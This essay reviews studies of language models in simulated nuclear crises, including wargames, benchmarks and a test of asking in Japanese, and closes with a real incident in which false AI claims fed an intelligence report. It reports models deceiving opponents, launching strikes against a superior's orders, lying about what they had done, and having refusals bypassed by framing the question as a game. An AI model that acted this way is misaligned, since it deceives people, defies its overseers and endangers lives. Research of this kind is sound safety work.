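GPT-5.2 reached full strategic war twice, both times because accidents escalated the action it had chosen. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose full strategic war, and it did so once.

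The figures for tactical use cover every action that Payne scored at or above a tactical strike, including two that are threats to destroy cities. They also seem to include actions that accidents had made more forceful, as the figures for full war do. Payne first gives the paper's figure of 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and later as the share in which at least one side reached the tactical level. It does not mean that any model used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of its games.

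No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. The mildest action taken was to return forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Losing models sometimes fought less fiercely, but they conceded nothing either. Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

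The game's rules offer a simpler explanation. Whatever one side gained, the other lost, and a side that withdrew while its opponent advanced lost territory. Fighting weakened both armies, but deaths did not count against the winner. In Fearon's model, rivals have a reason to settle because war destroys something they could have shared. Payne's game left out most of that loss and gave the players no way to divide the territory by agreement. A nuclear strike could therefore be a sensible move within the game, and a model that launched one may still have understood that nuclear war is a disaster.

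### Signals, threats and forecasts

Claude judged its opponents most accurately, but it also reached the tactical level and threatened cities more often than the other models, so in these games the best judgement did not come with the most restraint. Its forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. In games without a deadline, Claude won all six of its matches against the other two models.

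Claude achieved this partly by deception. Its mild actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but its actions in the middle of the scale went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time, and its most forceful actions did so 60 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 usually did what it said, and in games without a deadline it usually said it would hold back. Claude recognised this and kept advancing. Three models are too few to show that skill at forecasting makes an agent aggressive, but Claude's record shows that an agent can use that skill to exploit a peaceful opponent.

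Threats seldom worked. Payne counted 285 conditional threats, in which one side said what it would do if the other took some step. The opponent backed off on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to carry them out, so its opponents learned to ignore them. This is the problem of commitment that Schelling described, and the models discussed it at length without solving it. In every game where one country was overtaking the other, Payne also found a model using the logic of preventive war, arguing that it should act before the balance shifted. In one of these arguments, the model cited the scenario's warning that the opportunity might not come again, so the idea was not entirely the model's.

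Payne's instructions also gave each leader a personality. Beta's leader was cunning, dramatic and unpredictable, with a high tolerance for risk. When Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", it was partly playing its assigned character. Payne answers that each model played both countries and that the differences between models remained. That is a good defence of his claim that the models differ, but it does not show that the high level of aggression they shared came from the models rather than the instructions.

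Two copies of the same model did not reliably make peace either. When Claude played itself, the crisis reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and one side won on turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went further than saying it was considering nuclear weapons. The two games used different scenarios, so the comparison is rough. Still, Gawdat's two AIs would need more in common than intelligence and a way of thinking to settle a war in a microsecond.

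### How a deadline changed GPT-5.2

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had won outright by then, the one with more territory won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two kinds of game.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached the tactical level | 17% | 100% |
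| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |

On Payne's scale, 175 means moving tactical nuclear weapons closer to the enemy, and 900 lies between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning.

In one game, GPT-5.2 and Claude competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind going into the last turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then made a tactical strike and won.

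In another game, GPT-5.2's government faced overthrow if it lost to Gemini. GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, and Gemini came to treat GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as bluffs. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical strikes, which it described as limited to military targets and away from cities. An accident turned them into a full nuclear attack.

Payne suspects that this behaviour comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate as helpful and harmless. He suggests that this training gave GPT-5.2 a strong reluctance to escalate, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome, but acknowledges that he cannot prove this explanation from outside OpenAI. Even when facing certain defeat, GPT-5.2 tried to spare civilians and never chose the most extreme action.

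Part of the change may be a last-round effect, which may also explain why GPT-5.2 defected at the end of De Melo and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. In the last round, a losing country can no longer wait for its position to improve, and it has no retaliation to fear.

The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from those without. They included one in which the government would fall if it lost, and one in which the enemy was supposedly about to launch a nuclear attack. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories. However, he reports that GPT-5.2 backed down in earlier rounds of the second scenario, before he enforced its deadline, which supports his interpretation. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to run each scenario many times both with and without a deadline.

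The scenario about an imminent attack also led Gemini to choose all-out war deliberately. Payne told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and that whoever hesitated would face annihilation. Gemini took this at face value and attacked on turn 4. In another game, Claude received the same warning but noticed that it had only moderate confidence in the intelligence. It first returned its forces to their original positions, because acting on bad information could cause the war it was trying to prevent. People hope for this kind of clear thinking from an intelligent leader. Claude later built up pressure on its opponent and won.

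### Nuclear questions asked one at a time

The models look much more restrained in an August 2026 study in which they made single decisions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers placed different real countries in the decision-maker's role and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

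About half of the scenarios concerned escalation. In these, the model advised a nuclear-armed country to do one of five things: not escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers. ERNIE and GLM are both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

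Payne's figures are higher partly because he counted games instead of decisions. If a model chose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time on every turn, it would have about a 28 per cent chance of choosing it at least once in 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games. That is still far below the 64 to 86 per cent that he found. His models also faced opponents that kept escalating, under rules that rewarded force. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so a difference between models cannot explain why its results differed.

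The answers also changed between runs. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent, giving the same answer in all five runs 72 per cent of the time. It recommended no escalation more often than any other model (58 per cent), but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9 per cent), so consistency did not guarantee restraint. Still, a model whose answer changes when the question is repeated has not reached a settled conclusion that war is wrong.

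The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on the wording of the scenario. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that it could consider a nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and a good adviser might take them into account. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

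Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it advised against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven. The only options in the arms-control scenarios were to cooperate or not. In a follow-up test, models could reject the listed options and write their own, and they did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers. All 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. Some of the apparent hostility to treaties may therefore have been concern about whether the other side would keep its promises, which is reasonable when nobody can enforce them.

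Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' and do not say which answers were right. A rate of 23 per cent for nuclear options is not necessarily alarming, because the scenarios were serious crises and nobody knows how often a panel of generals or diplomats would have made the same recommendation.

### Asking in Japanese

Changing the language of the question can change a model's decision about nuclear war. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a game between Alpha, which had nuclear weapons, and Beta, which had none. Nine rounds of escalation had already taken place, and the model advised Alpha on the tenth and last move by choosing a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch. A launch would destroy Beta and win the game, and Beta could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that Alpha's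 leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics.

In one version, Alpha was losing badly and could win only by launching. In another, the two sides were level. In the third, Alpha was so far ahead that it would win anyway, so a launch would kill people for almost no benefit. Each model played each version 30 times in each language. The table shows how often some of the models launched when the question was in English and in Japanese.

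| Model | Alpha losing | Sides level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10%, then 0% | 33%, then 0% | 7%, then 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, then 90% | 93%, then 17% | 40%, then 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, then 43% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 100% | 53%, then 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 93% | 100%, then 97% |

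The other four models launched most of the time in both languages. Japanese affected only models that already hesitated in English, and not all of those.

Touchent then varied the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately, using Sonnet in the version where Alpha was already winning. When the question was in English, Sonnet launched 93 per cent of the time if told to reason in English and 37 per cent if told to reason in Japanese. Asking the question in Japanese made much less difference if Sonnet reasoned in English. The instruction to reason in English itself had a large effect, since Sonnet had launched only 40 per cent of the time in English without it.

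In Japanese, Sonnet more often brought up the moral harm of a launch and the millions who would die. In English, it launched in 1 of 13 games when its reasoning included moral terms, and in 11 of 17 when its reasoning did not. Touchent cautions that this does not prove that the moral thoughts caused the restraint, because the model produces its reasons and its decision together. Touchent also suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on the victims. Japanese has special words for the pianos and streetcars that survived the atomic bombs. Touchent's guess is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check what text the models were trained on.

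Sonnet could raise the moral objection in either language, but it was more likely to do so in one of them, even though its general ability and the situation were the same. So an agent that has the relevant moral knowledge may still fail to apply it, for reasons unrelated to its intelligence.

When tested in English, Claude Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models, avoided needless destruction, much as Gawdat's argument from waste would predict. It never launched when Alpha was level or winning. But it did not refuse to destroy an enemy when a launch was the only way to win. In that situation it launched 90 per cent of the time, far more often than the smaller Haiku did.

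The test was designed so that launching was always the best move for a player who cared only about winning. Touchent also had to present the decision as part of an academic board game, because several models, Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. The launch rates leave out these refusals, which are evidence of restraint but weak protection if someone can avoid them by calling the war a game.

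### Small changes that reduce escalation

Brief instructions can also make a model more peaceful. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) rebuilt Rivera and colleagues' wargame using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored each action on a scale from −2 (steps towards peace) to 60 (a nuclear attack) and ran each version of the game ten times.

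| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Asking the model to plan how to balance its goals against the risks | 28% |
| Making its answers much less random | 48% |
| Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting | 57% |

Telling the model how conflicts escalate (first row) made little difference to the score, whereas directing it to look for a way out (last row) more than halved it. In this small model, at least, changing the goal had more effect than adding information. The last change also eliminated nuclear attacks, although the simulated countries still escalated somewhat over the 14 days.

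Elbaum and Panter's experiment is too limited to support their conclusion that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. They tested one small model, and their game did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so the model's restraint may have sacrificed aims that a real government would refuse to give up. Users could also add a sentence asking for victory instead of de-escalation.

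In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games about American attempts to gain control of Greenland. All eight became more escalatory when the instructions presented an American takeover as a real possibility. When the instructions stressed international law and the Greenlanders' right to decide their own future, escalation fell almost to its normal level. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are newer than those in the other crisis studies. No comparable test of models from late 2026 seems to have appeared.

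### Does stronger reasoning help?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of intelligence. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Nuclear Deployed*, running 14,400 simulations in which 12 models made high-stakes decisions on their own. Some models launched nuclear strikes without being asked, sometimes against a superior's orders, and some deceived people about what they had done. Among ordinary models, those that reasoned better made fewer catastrophic choices. But reasoning models similar to OpenAI's o1 did not follow this trend, and the researchers concluded that better reasoning does not reliably reduce the danger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, refused every time in the war scenarios.

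The trend among ordinary models is the best evidence for the claim in any of these studies, but it could also arise because companies that build more capable models may put more work into safety training. Rivera and colleagues' results fit this explanation. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback, escalated most, and the ordinary version of GPT-4 escalated much less. The three Claude models in Touchent's study show no steady trend from the smallest to the largest.

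Researchers could test this better by training versions of one model that differ in ability but not in safety training, and putting them all through the same crises. They could at least vary how long a single model reasons before it acts, as Li and Shirado did in their cooperation games. Touchent ran the reasoning models only at a low effort setting, and Payne compared three models that differed in almost every respect.

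The models' choices may also reflect their training text more than their reasoning. Payne notes that they learned from a large body of Cold War writing in which strategists treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. If a model threatens a strike because an adviser in a book from 1960 would have done so, its choice is poor evidence of what an intelligent mind would conclude for itself. Restraint may be imitated too, since people have written at least as much about the horrors of nuclear war. But this objection does not make the results less relevant to the near future, because a model that a government uses in a real crisis will have learned from the same books.

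Role-play raises a similar doubt. A model that threatens an imaginary city may have no wish to harm a real one, just as an actor who plays a murderer has no wish to kill anyone. This is a strong reason not to treat the experiments as evidence of what the models want. It gives less reassurance about what they would do, because a government that consulted a model in a crisis would also give it a role, a description of the enemy and an instruction to protect the country's interests. The model might have no reliable way to tell that situation from a game.

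### A false report about a Chinese ship

An AI that never chooses war, even in a game, can still make war more likely by supplying false information. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026), CNN reported in September 2026 that the American military had come close to intercepting a Chinese ship after an intelligence report wrongly claimed it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, adds that a human wrote the analysis but relied on false claims from an AI model.

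China might have only protested an interception, so it is hard to say how close the two countries came to fighting. The incident could have happened without anyone involved wanting a war. The model made a false claim, the analyst believed it, and commanders prepared to act on what looked like evidence of a serious threat. A more accurate model, or an analyst who checked its claims, would have made this mistake less likely.
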